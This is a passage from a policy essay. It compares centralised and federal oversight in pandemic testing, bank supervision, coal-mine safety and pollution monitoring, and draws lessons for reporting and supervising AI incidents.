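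A unitary government could make these changes with one set of national laws. However, some of the response began locally. Hospitals and local governments set up the first drive-through testing centres in late February, and the national government then spread the idea. The new powers also reduced patients' privacy. Early notices described patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could identify them, and in March the national human rights commission asked for less detail.

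South Korea was already a unitary state during the 2015 MERS outbreak, when its government withheld the names of affected hospitals, so its constitution cannot explain why it handled COVID-19 better. The 2015 disaster and the laws that followed it can explain the improvement.

### A single American test

On 4 February, the same day that South Korea approved Kogene's test, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first American test, which came from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the federal health department's watchdog, the CDC sent its kit to 115 laboratories, and by 10 February ten public health laboratories had reported that one component did not work. Two days later the number was 26. These laboratories could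 not use the kits, and the FDA had authorised no other test.

The FDA dealt with the makers of tests and had little contact with the laboratories using them. It assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing, but news reports led it to doubt this. On 21 February the CDC told it that only seven were.

The FDA's investigator blamed contamination during manufacturing. A second review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), concluded only that contamination could not be ruled out. It also describes the conditions that made an error likely. The laboratory in charge had two or three scientists and no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 extra staff and received around 13, some of them part-time. Under time pressure, a second laboratory departed from its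 usual practice by making the test ingredients at the same time as the viral material used to check them. The CDC also shipped kits before it had finished quality control. An internal CDC review, described in KQED's *Officials Knew Coronavirus Test Was Flawed But Released It Anyway*, found that laboratory officials sent out the kit knowing it had a high failure rate.

Hospitals and universities could not easily fill the gap. In normal times the FDA let certified laboratories use tests they had developed themselves, but once the government had declared an emergency, the laboratories needed FDA authorisation. Many did not know that they could apply. A lack of virus samples also held developers back. Applicants needed samples to prove that their tests worked, but most developers could not get them until mid- or late March.

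On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Five days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing before it reviewed their applications. Seven laboratories did so within a week, and 65 by late March. Reuters reported in mid-March that South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people and the United States about 60,000. Relative to population, South Korea had tested about thirty times as many people.

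Researchers in Seattle could have looked for the virus much sooner. The Seattle Flu Study had collected nasal swabs from residents since autumn 2018 to detect epidemics, as *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics* explains. Helen Chu, one of its leaders, asked for permission to test the swabs for the new virus. According to the New York Times, officials objected that the study's laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and that participants had not agreed to this use. The team went ahead without approval on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled.

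*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) later compared 453 virus genomes from patients in the state and found that most descended from a single introduction in late January or early February. The virus had therefore spread locally for several weeks before anyone looked for it systematically. Existing systems that tracked respiratory symptoms had missed it because flu was causing the same symptoms, according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*.

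This was a central bottleneck inside a federation. American states have their own health departments and laboratories, and wide powers to quarantine people and close businesses. But federal law controlled which tests they could use, and nearly all of them depended on the same faulty kit, so their testing failed at the same time and they could not back one another up. South Korea, a unitary state, had more independent sources of tests. The FDA loosened its control in March, when it let first New York and then the other states oversee tests that their own laboratories had developed.

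Opening the market also led to the sale of some poor tests. From 16 March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without review. By the end of April 164 were on sale, and on 4 May the FDA began requiring applications again.

### Two federations that did better

Germany and Australia are also federations, but they avoided the American mistake. In mid-January a team at the Charité hospital in Berlin published one of the first tests for the virus, and accredited German laboratories could introduce tests without waiting for a national agency to distribute a kit. When a car-parts company near Munich reported an infected employee in late January, Bavarian health officials traced the contacts and stopped the outbreak at 16 cases.

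German states began closing schools around 12 March. *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19* reports that around that time, daily cases nationwide rose from under 100 to 4,000 within two weeks. The chancellor and the states' leaders agreed on common measures in joint meetings, and each state then put them into its own law.

Australia's prime minister and state leaders formed a "national cabinet" on 13 March 2020. The federal government closed the national border, and several states closed theirs. Quarantine failures at Melbourne hotels led to a second wave that killed nearly 800 people, but the other states kept it out. Western Australia could keep its border closed even when the federal government disliked the closure, an advantage that regions of a unitary state normally lack. Being an island also helped Australia, as it helped New Zealand, which is unitary.

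### Did federalism affect the number of deaths?

In one comparison of pandemic deaths, federal states did not do consistently better or worse than unitary ones. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimates how many people would have died from any cause without the pandemic, then compares this with actual deaths over 52 weeks before mass vaccination. The results therefore don't depend on how each country defined a COVID-19 death.

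| Country | Structure | Deaths compared with a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Unitary | 3–6% lower |
| Australia | Federal | 3–6% lower |
| South Korea | Unitary | No detectable change |
| Denmark | Unitary | 2–5% higher |
| England and Wales | Part of a unitary state | 15–20% higher |
| Switzerland | Federal | 15–20% higher |
| Belgium | Federal | 15–20% higher |
| Poland | Unitary | At least 20% higher |
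| United States | Federal | At least 20% higher |

Excess deaths differed widely between federations. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* puts them at about 158 per 100,000 people in Belgium and 4 in Australia by December 2020. With differences this large and only a dozen or so rich federations to compare, an effect of federalism would have to be very large to be detectable.

Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, tested the narrower claim that decentralized states suffer more conflict between levels of government in a crisis. They studied laws, political decisions and news reports from Germany and Italy between March and August 2020. Germany is more decentralized than Italy but had fewer legal and political disputes, which they attribute to its cooperative institutions and political culture. A comparison of two countries cannot establish a general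 rule, and fewer disputes do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Still, the result contradicts the claim that more decentralization always brings more conflict.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), the broadest statistical study, compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 but did not include federalism among its variables. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and death rates among infected people for factors such as age. It then tested the adjusted rates against indices of preparedness, health-care capacity and political conditions. Neither the preparedness scores nor the measure of electoral democracy predicted either rate.

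Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections. Countries with more trust in government also had fewer, but this association was weaker. If these relationships were causal, raising trust between people to Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. The relationships may not be causal, because Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and trust between people is associated with lower inequality and less corruption, which might be the real causes. Data on trust were also missing for some countries.

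Poor records are another difficulty. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their infections and deaths. Uncorrected official figures therefore make these countries look worse than they were. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but only with modelled estimates.

Death rates also varied widely within the United States. In a 2023 study of American states, Bollyky and another group of colleagues found that the death rate up to July 2022, adjusted for age and health, was about four times as high in Arizona as in Hawaii. The states had the same federal constitution and mostly the same vaccines, but their governors chose very different rules on masks and business closures. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also links higher trust to lower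 death rates within the country.

Outcomes also varied within Germany, despite its joint meetings. According to *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality*, life expectancy in 2021 was 1.58 years below its expected level in Thuringia, in the east, and 0.13 years below in Schleswig-Holstein, in the north.

### China's late exit

China's reported COVID-19 figures looked excellent for nearly three years. It reported 4,791 deaths by the end of 2020, or about three per million people, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The count was already uncertain, since Wuhan had raised its total by half in a single revision in April 2020. But no plausible correction would bring China's 2020 death rate close to that of the United States or Belgium.

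Zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak, worked less well against the more contagious variants of 2022. Local officials faced punishment for letting cases spread, so they had strong reasons to lock down too much. The leadership had praised the policy as proof that China's political system was superior, which made it hard to abandon. After protests in several cities, the government dropped most controls in December 2022, when only 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose.

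The official statistics then became unreliable. The National Health Commission at first counted only deaths from respiratory failure, and on 25 December it stopped publishing daily figures. In January it reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals since early December. Xiao and colleagues, in a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, used obituaries at three universities and internet searches for funeral-related words to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range from 0.7 million to 4.4 million. University staff may not represent the whole country, but even the bottom of the range is more than ten times the official figure.

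Zero-COVID also delayed reform of the warning system. The health ministry published a draft of a stronger infectious-disease law in October 2020, but China did not adopt the revised law until April 2025. Yang attributes the delay partly to zero-COVID, because the strategy's legitimacy depended on its success and this left little room to examine the mistakes made in Wuhan.

The new law lets officials take the strictest measures against a disease whose cause they do not yet know. Other new rules protect people who report outbreaks, set up public hotlines and, since February 2026, reward the first to report a major outbreak. Yang expects China to handle the next epidemic better, but notes that reporting bad news can still damage an official's career.

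### What carries over to AI

A duty to report AI incidents could fail as China's outbreak reporting system did. The hospital offices that should have reported the Wuhan cases answered to officials whom the report would embarrass, and an AI company's testers answer to executives whom an incident report could embarrass. An online portal to a national regulator would change little if a manager had to approve every entry. Employees would need legal protection and a way to report without going through their managers, as people who report outbreaks in China now have.

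Wuhan's market rule also shows how a reporting threshold can be too strict. A law that required developers to report only harm their models had demonstrably caused would miss many early cases, because victims of cyberattacks can rarely tell which model the attackers used, if any.

The faulty American test kit is an argument against having one agency test all AI models, and South Korea's use of several test makers shows an alternative. Approved evaluators would still need checking, because wrongly clearing a model that can help make a pathogen could do far more damage than a bad antibody test.

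Other parts of the COVID-19 record are a poor guide to governing AI. Infected people turned up in hospitals abroad, so doctors in Thailand could reveal what officials in Wuhan had not. Nobody outside the company developing an AI model can observe it this way before release, so other countries can gather independent evidence only afterward.

The figures on delay do not apply to AI either. Each week of delay did so much harm in China because infections multiply, whereas most misuse of AI does not spread from victim to victim. Self-replicating malware does spread this way, and it can cross the world in hours, so even a one-day delay may be too long.

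Controlling AI probably also depends on the trust of different people. Lockdowns need the cooperation of millions, while withdrawing a model from a company's servers needs the cooperation of one firm. China's capacity to move tens of thousands of medical workers and confine whole cities, which it showed after 20 January, would therefore add little to its control of AI.

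## Bank supervision before and after 2008

COVID-19 tested how governments detect and contain a threat, but bank supervision provides much more evidence on how they make companies comply. Governments have inspected banks for over a century, banks fail often enough to study statistically, and state and federal regulators in the United States enforce the same rules on the same banks. Economists can therefore measure whether state or federal regulators are stricter, which is difficult in most industries.

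### Two examiners for one bank

An American bank gets its charter, the licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC also insures deposits, so it pays when a bank fails.

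Examiners visit each bank, read its loan files and question its managers. They then rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme difficulty). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. If examiners find serious problems, the supervisor can order the bank to change its practices or remove its senior managers.

The Riegle Act of 1994 aimed to spare state banks from two examinations in the same year by letting state and federal supervisors take turns. A bank has one examination a year, or one every 18 months if it is smaller.

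A plain comparison of state and national banks would mislead, because a weak bank might have chosen its charter to get the supervisor it expected to be lenient. Under the rotation, state and federal examiners alternate on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. If both applied the rules alike, the average rating should not depend on whose turn it was.

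Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen under federal examiners and partly recover under state examiners. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as downgrading almost twice as often as state examiners, but the ratio was 1.6 for the whole sample and 2.7 for the Federal Reserve alone.

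Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less while a federal supervisor was in charge, but they did not lend less. Some began adjusting their accounts about six months before a federal visit, so the ratings may understate how much the supervisors differed.

A wider gap between a bank's federal and state ratings predicted trouble, which suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to fall later to a rating of 4 or 5. States with relatively lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's 2008 rescue money by 2012. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, since the calendar determined who examined a bank but not how lenient each state was. State supervisors disputed some of the data and objected that two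 of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the supervisors in the comparison.

The results partly support Landau's case for backup. Federal examiners often acted on problems that state examiners had missed or tolerated. But the rotation weakened this protection, because the examiners took turns instead of both examining each bank. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks entering the rotation with similar national banks and savings banks whose supervision had not changed. The rotating banks, which now faced the stricter examiner only half as often, received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital.

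### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state examiners were more lenient than federal ones because they were protecting the local economy, lacked resources or were corrupt. The local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and federal ones widened by about 50%. A comparable fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. A state that closes a bank loses jobs and local lending, while an insurance fund that banks across the country pay into covers the depositors. State examiners were therefore most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most needed strict supervision.

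Resources mattered less, though states that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, came closer to the federal standard. The 2014 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that resources explain the gap "to some extent".

There was no sign that corruption explained the gap, since states with more convictions of corrupt officials did not have more lenient examiners. Examiners also did not seem to be going easy on banks in the hope of a job. Leniency was lowest where many of them later moved into private finance, perhaps because banks hire capable examiners.

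A central agency can be lenient too. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, supervised Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets whose collapse in September 2008 remains the largest bank failure in American history. The thrift office and the FDIC had quarrelled over how to handle the bank, and a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on the resulting delay. The thrift office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved under its supervision in 2007 after the OCC began looking more closely at how the company valued houses. This was regulatory arbitrage between two federal agencies. Congress voted to abolish the thrift office in 2010.

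### The 2004 exemption for national banks

Many states, starting with North Carolina in 1999, passed laws against predatory lending, or making loans on terms likely to harm the borrower. The laws restricted penalties for early repayment, for example, or required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the loan. According to *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws that went well beyond federal law by the end of 2006. The federal law of 1994 applied only to loans with extremely high interest or fees, and lenders made almost none of those.

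In February 2004 the OCC exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws, arguing that only federal law should govern their lending. The OCC pointed out that its rule also prohibited unfair and deceptive practices, but it had no legal authority to define those practices and could only act against individual banks. For national banks, the rule therefore replaced specific state prohibitions with a general federal standard.

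Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so economists could use them to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. Ding and colleagues followed about 1.1 million subprime and similar mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They recorded which borrowers were at least 90 days behind on payments at some point between December 2006 and December 2008.

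Before the exemption, a fixed-rate refinancing loan from a national bank had 35% lower odds of default in a state with a strict law than in a state without one. Afterwards the odds were only 14% lower. Worsening housing markets could have caused part of this change, so Ding and colleagues adjusted for the change at independent mortgage companies over the same period. After the adjustment, the rise in the odds of default was 20%. For adjustable-rate refinancing loans, the rise was about 1% at first and then zero. Loans for buying a home showed no clear effect, perhaps because the state laws covered them less tightly.

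*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), the later journal article by Ding, Quercia and colleagues, also finds that default risk rose more among exempt loans, but its most robust results are for adjustable-rate refinancing loans. This change from the earlier study makes the size of the effect on any one type of loan uncertain. Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010) notes that a programme for state attorneys general funded the study. Those officials had an interest in keeping state laws in force.

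*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) provides independent support. It found that after the exemption, national banks in states with predatory lending laws made more loans with penalties for early repayment, compared with national banks in other states. Such penalties make it expensive to escape a bad loan by refinancing. An early draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), found that national banks were about 14% more likely than other lenders to include the penalty.

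The exemption also affected lenders that it did not cover. Di Maggio and colleagues found that where national banks had a large share of the market, competing lenders began to sell more loans with risky features that state law had not restricted, such as delayed repayment of the amount borrowed and low introductory rates. In the 2015 draft, these competitors' loans became 3.5% more likely to default in the counties where competition from national banks was strongest.

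Still, the exemption explains only a small part of the mortgage crisis. The 2015 draft attributes about 10% of the increase in loans with predatory features to the exemption. National banks' share of high-cost lending in the states with strict laws rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, so other lenders still made four-fifths of these loans. Strict state laws reduced the damage but did not prevent the boom, and independent mortgage companies, which the states did regulate, had higher default rates than national banks throughout.

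Federal examiners applied the same standards to the same banks more strictly than state examiners did, and with less concern for local jobs. But federal pre-emption made lending riskier, because in 2004 a federal agency replaced strict rules with weaker ones. Whether pre-emption makes people safer therefore depends on what replaces the old rule and whether anyone enforces it.

Ding and colleagues recommend a federal minimum that states may exceed. That would leave national lenders with many different laws to follow, which the OCC wanted to avoid. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went some way towards a minimum. It ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries and created a federal consumer agency, which later required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*, however, the OCC reaffirmed its broad view of pre-emption after the act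 passed.

### Northern Rock and the rescues of October 2008

Britain had no state-level supervisors who could disagree with national ones, but in 1997 it divided responsibility for banks among three national bodies. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks. The Bank of England looked after the financial system as a whole and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury controlled public money.

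Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, raised most of its funds from investors rather than depositors. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's own models for estimating risk, which allowed it to hold less capital, and in July the bank raised its dividend. Credit markets seized up on 9 August. Within days Northern Rock told the FSA it was in trouble, and the three bodies spent the next month looking for a buyer and discussing other solutions.

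On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, before the authorities were ready to announce it. Customers queued for days to withdraw their savings, with good reason, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The run subsided after the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. The House of Commons Treasury Committee later criticised the Financial Services Authority's supervision and found that no one had clearly been in charge. The three authorities responsible had been warned promptly, but each had only part of the power to act.

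A year later the same three bodies acted within days. On 7 October 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland came within hours of running out of cash. The next morning the government offered up to £50 billion in capital to British banks, along with much larger loans and guarantees. On 13 October it announced that £37 billion would go to Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. Ministers did not have to wait for Parliament to vote on the plan. They also had a year's experience with Northern Rock, and an emergency law from February 2008 that let them take over failing banks.

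The US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion on 20 September 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the rescue bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House accepted it two days later. The Treasury had planned to buy banks' bad assets, but on 14 October it announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead, as Britain was doing.

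The American delay came from the separation of Congress and the president, not from the division of power between Washington and the states, so it is not evidence that unitary states handle financial crises faster. Germany, a federation, took five days that October to pass a rescue law worth almost €500 billion, and the chamber representing its states approved it on the same day as the Bundestag. American agencies that already had the necessary powers also moved quickly. The Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the FDIC took over Washington Mutual and sold it to JPMorgan Chase in one evening. In all three countries, officials moved fastest when they had legal powers ready or a legislature willing to grant them.

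Britain abolished the FSA in 2013 and gave the job of keeping banks sound to the Bank of England.

### The euro area moves supervision to the centre

Until 2014 each euro-area country supervised its own banks. On 4 November that year the European Central Bank (ECB) took over about 130 of the largest, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities kept the rest. Capital rules stayed the same, so economists could study a change of supervisor without a change of law, as with the American rotation.

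Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans, and large banks estimate that risk with their own models, which supervisors approve. A lenient supervisor can therefore let a bank hold less capital without changing any rule. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared loans to the same German company from different banks, some newly under the ECB and others still under the German authorities. After the ECB took over, the risk weights that its banks reported for the same borrower rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the other banks. Actual losses on those loans did not change, so riskier lending does not explain the rise.

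Before the ECB took over their supervision, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrower, although their loss rates on these loans were higher. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the German authorities had favoured large banks and that the ECB removed this bias. Among banks of similar size, those whose ECB supervisory teams included fewer Germans reported higher risk.

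The motive seems to differ from the American one. The German authorities went easier on large banks, which have more resources for winning over a supervisor. They did not go easier on banks with heavy losses, as they might have done to protect the local economy.

Central supervision had drawbacks. Haselmann and colleagues found that the models of ECB-supervised banks became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones among the less risky loans, which suggests that the ECB knew less about local firms. ECB-supervised banks cut lending to the same firm by about 10% more than other banks did, and the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised. Sales and employment at companies that relied on the large banks fell relative to those at other companies.

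Central supervision may have had a better economic effect in Europe. In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues analysed 15 European credit registers and found that it reduced lending to risky firms but increased lending to firms with no late payments, especially from banks active in countries under financial stress.

The ECB still depends on national authorities. When it reviewed how banks valued their assets, it disagreed with many valuations that national supervisors had accepted. *Accounting enforcement and bank transparency under hierarchical supervision in a Banking Union* finds that banks moved towards the ECB's preferences even though these were not binding, but moved less where the national supervisor wanted something different.

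### Peer-to-peer lending in China

Chinese peer-to-peer platforms let savers lend to strangers online without a bank in between. By the official count, about 5,000 were operating at the peak. Some were frauds. Ezubao, which authorities shut down in December 2015, had taken about 50 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) from some 900,000 people, mostly for investment projects that did not exist.

Under rules issued in 2016, the central banking regulator set standards for how platforms should behave, and provincial governments had to register the platforms and deal with those that failed. The provinces' financial offices were often small, and many also had the job of promoting the local finance industry. A platform's savers could live anywhere in the country, so its home city had little reason to supervise it closely.

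Platforms were supposed to register by mid-2018, but the provinces never completed the process. Hundreds of platforms collapsed that summer. Savers travelled to Beijing to protest outside the banking regulator, and police sent them home. The central government then pushed the whole industry to close. In August 2020, the head of the regulator said savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, or about $115 billion. By November, no platforms were left.

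The central government shares the blame because it publicly encouraged online finance in 2014 but issued no detailed rules for the platforms until 2016. In 2023 it created a new national financial regulator and gave the local branches of central agencies the main role in supervising finance locally. It also told local governments' regulators to stop promoting the industry and only supervise it. This removes the conflict of interest that had made them lenient, but Beijing could still act late the next time it favours a new industry.

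### How AI developers differ from banks

An American bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, without moving its branches, staff or customers. A frontier AI developer would also have to move its researchers, so supervisors should have less reason to compete for AI companies by being lenient. But American state examiners were also lenient because they cared about local jobs, and that motive does not depend on a company's ability to move.

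In the euro area, strict central supervision of banks above a size threshold pushed some risky lending to banks below it. The AI Act's computing threshold creates a similar boundary for the EU's AI Office, and a company might move risky work to a model just under it.

Leniency would also be harder to detect in AI regulation. Agarwal and colleagues could compare state and federal examiners because both rated the same banks on the same five-point scale, year after year. AI regulators have no shared scale, so a state could be lenient with its developers for years without this appearing in any data.

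The FDIC had a direct financial interest in catching weak banks early. If JPMorgan Chase had not bought Washington Mutual, that one failure would have emptied the deposit insurance fund. No agency has a comparable fund that must pay when an AI model causes a disaster. A law could create one by requiring developers to contribute in proportion to their risk, but its administrators would have to estimate that risk without the data on thousands of past failures that bank insurers can use.

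## Coal mines, nuclear plants and workplace inspection

Industrial safety offers a more direct test than banking of whether central or regional inspection keeps people safer, because deaths can be counted, while bank supervisors can disagree for years about whether a loan is sound. But high death counts can end officials' careers, which gives them a reason to falsify the figures. Most of the evidence comes from China, where the central government has several times changed who inspects mines or measures pollution.

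### China's coal mines under central and provincial control

Until 1998 China's central Ministry of Coal Industry ran the country's large state mines, which produced about half of its coal. In March 1998 the central government handed these loss-making mines to the provinces, hoping to make them profitable. The provinces collected the mines' taxes and took over safety supervision. In February 2001 the central government created the State Administration of Coal Mine Safety and took supervision back, but the provinces kept the mines.

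*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) uses these two reforms to study how officials and mines collude. A 2011 draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, sets out the model. A mine can produce coal more cheaply by a dangerous method, but it must bribe local officials to allow it. The officials accept if the bribe and the extra tax revenue are worth more than m × p × R, where p is the chance of an accident, m is the chance that the centre finds out and punishes them, and R is the value of their future career. If an accident has a 10% chance and officials can hide half of all accidents, their expected loss is 5% of R. Officials gain more from the deal when they keep a larger share of the taxes, while newspapers deter them by raising m.

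The draft covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Over that period, the large state mines averaged 2.45 deaths per million tonnes of coal. During the three years of provincial control, the rate was 1.0 to 1.3 deaths higher, a difference of about half the average.

Every province took over its mines at the same time, so this comparison cannot rule out other causes that affected the whole country in 1998. Jia and Nie also compared provinces. Each province had a vice-governor in charge of safety, who was a native of the province about 43% of the time. Jia and Nie reasoned that natives had more trusted local contacts and could make illegal deals more easily.

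Under provincial control, provinces with a native vice-governor had roughly four to five more deaths per million tonnes of coal than the others. An exceptionally high death rate in Zhejiang in 1998 inflated the gap, but without it the gap was still between 2.0 and 3.6 deaths, depending on the year. There was no gap before 1998, and in most estimates it disappeared after 2001.

Jia and Nie think collusion explains this leniency. Harm to outsiders cannot explain it, because the miners worked in the province, and deaths were highest where the responsible official also came from there. Jia and Nie could not observe bribes, so loyalty to local employers is another possibility, but corruption did occur. After a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County, in the south, in July 2001, local officials helped the owner cover it up. The county's leader had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $400,000) in bribes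 over the previous two years.

Hidden deaths are unlikely to explain the results. Provinces could hide deaths more easily while they supervised the mines, and natives could presumably do so more easily than outsiders, so hiding deaths would have made the increase look smaller than it was.

The benefit of returning supervision to the centre is less certain. The death rate under provincial control was about 1.8 higher than in the three years before, but only 0.7 to 0.9 higher than in the five years after. The second difference could be due to chance. The provinces continued to manage the mines after 2001, so they still had much of the same reason to overlook danger.

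China's central government also ordered the closure of tens of thousands of small village mines, though local officials sometimes let them reopen. Reported coal-mine deaths fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 225 in 2020. Falsified figures may explain part of this 97% fall, but probably not most of it.

### Death ceilings

In 2004 China's central government began to give each province annual limits on accidental deaths, with separate "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang, in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), found that many of the death totals provinces reported were just below a ceiling and very few were just above one.

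A sharp drop exactly at the ceiling suggests that someone is adjusting the figures, because officials cannot control accidents precisely enough for better safety alone to produce it. Suppose a province averages 100 deaths a year and its ceiling is also 100. If the deaths occurred independently, the total would be between 91 and 100 in about 36% of years and between 101 and 110 in about 33%. Safety measures would lower the average, but they would not eliminate totals slightly above the ceiling while leaving those slightly below it common.

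Officials could also have stopped work at mines late in a year when the total was close to the ceiling, which would have saved some lives. But stopping work is unlikely to produce such a clean cut-off at the ceiling for many kinds of accident, including those on the roads. The cut-off does not show how many deaths officials hid, and a province could have improved safety and still hidden the last few deaths.

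Falsified figures complicate other research on Chinese workplaces. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of those at other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to win promotion. The targets may have made regulators stricter with connected companies, or given regulators more reason to hide deaths at those companies.

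Fisman told the American Economic Association that people who design incentives for safety inspectors should put themselves in the inspectors' position. Inspectors can respond by making workplaces safer or by manipulating the figures that measure their performance.

### Air monitors that report to Beijing

Satellites make false reports of air pollution easier to detect than false reports of deaths. Chinese cities used to measure their own air and count "Blue Sky Days", when pollution stayed below a cut-off. Conference slides published by ABFER (2026), an Asian network for research in economics and finance, cite an earlier study that found readings bunched at that cut-off, a pattern similar to the one in reported deaths.

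Around 2014 the central government introduced automatic pollution monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 monitoring stations. According to the American Economic Association, they used news reports to find the exact dates on which 123 cities switched monitors, then compared readings just before and after. Pollution varies with the weather and the season, but changing the monitors should not affect it, so a consistent jump in the readings at the switch means that the old readings, the new ones or both were wrong.

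Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no change in the air itself, according to the University of Chicago's *Reported PM₁₀ Concentrations Before and After Automation*, so the old readings had been too low. In a 2020 working paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities.

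The false readings probably harmed people's health. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had been buying too little protection. Searches for filters rose by about 20%, according to EPIC China, a research centre on energy and the environment.

Cities could still interfere with the new monitors because their environmental bureaus maintained the equipment. Officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose.

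In 2016 the environment ministry hired six private companies to run the stations. To limit local governments' influence over the companies, it assigned each one to cities in several provinces and paid them itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities gained influence anyway by giving their assigned company other work. The chance that a city had awarded its monitoring company a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were 57 or younger and could still win promotion.

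After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in those cities. Officials also took fewer actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station, presumably because the readings no longer gave them a reason to. In both studies, satellites exposed the false readings, which more ground stations run by the same companies might not have done.

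### What local agencies allowed in Tianjin

The central government can learn of a danger and still leave local officials to deal with it. Late on 12 August 2015 a chemical warehouse exploded in the port of Tianjin, a city of about 15 million people near Beijing. The explosion killed 165 people, most of them firefighters, and eight more are still missing.

Central government investigators concluded that highly flammable nitrocellulose had dried out and caught fire, and that the fire had spread to stored ammonium nitrate. The warehouse belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, which held about 11,300 tonnes of dangerous goods there. The nearest homes were about 600 metres away, although the rules required at least 1,000.

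Local agencies had allowed this at almost every stage. The city's planners approved the site. Its transport officials gave Ruihai temporary permission to handle dangerous chemicals, then let it continue for about eight months after the permission expired. A private safety assessor supplied false certificates. One of Ruihai's two main owners was the son of a former police chief at the port, and both owners hid their stakes by registering shares in other people's names.

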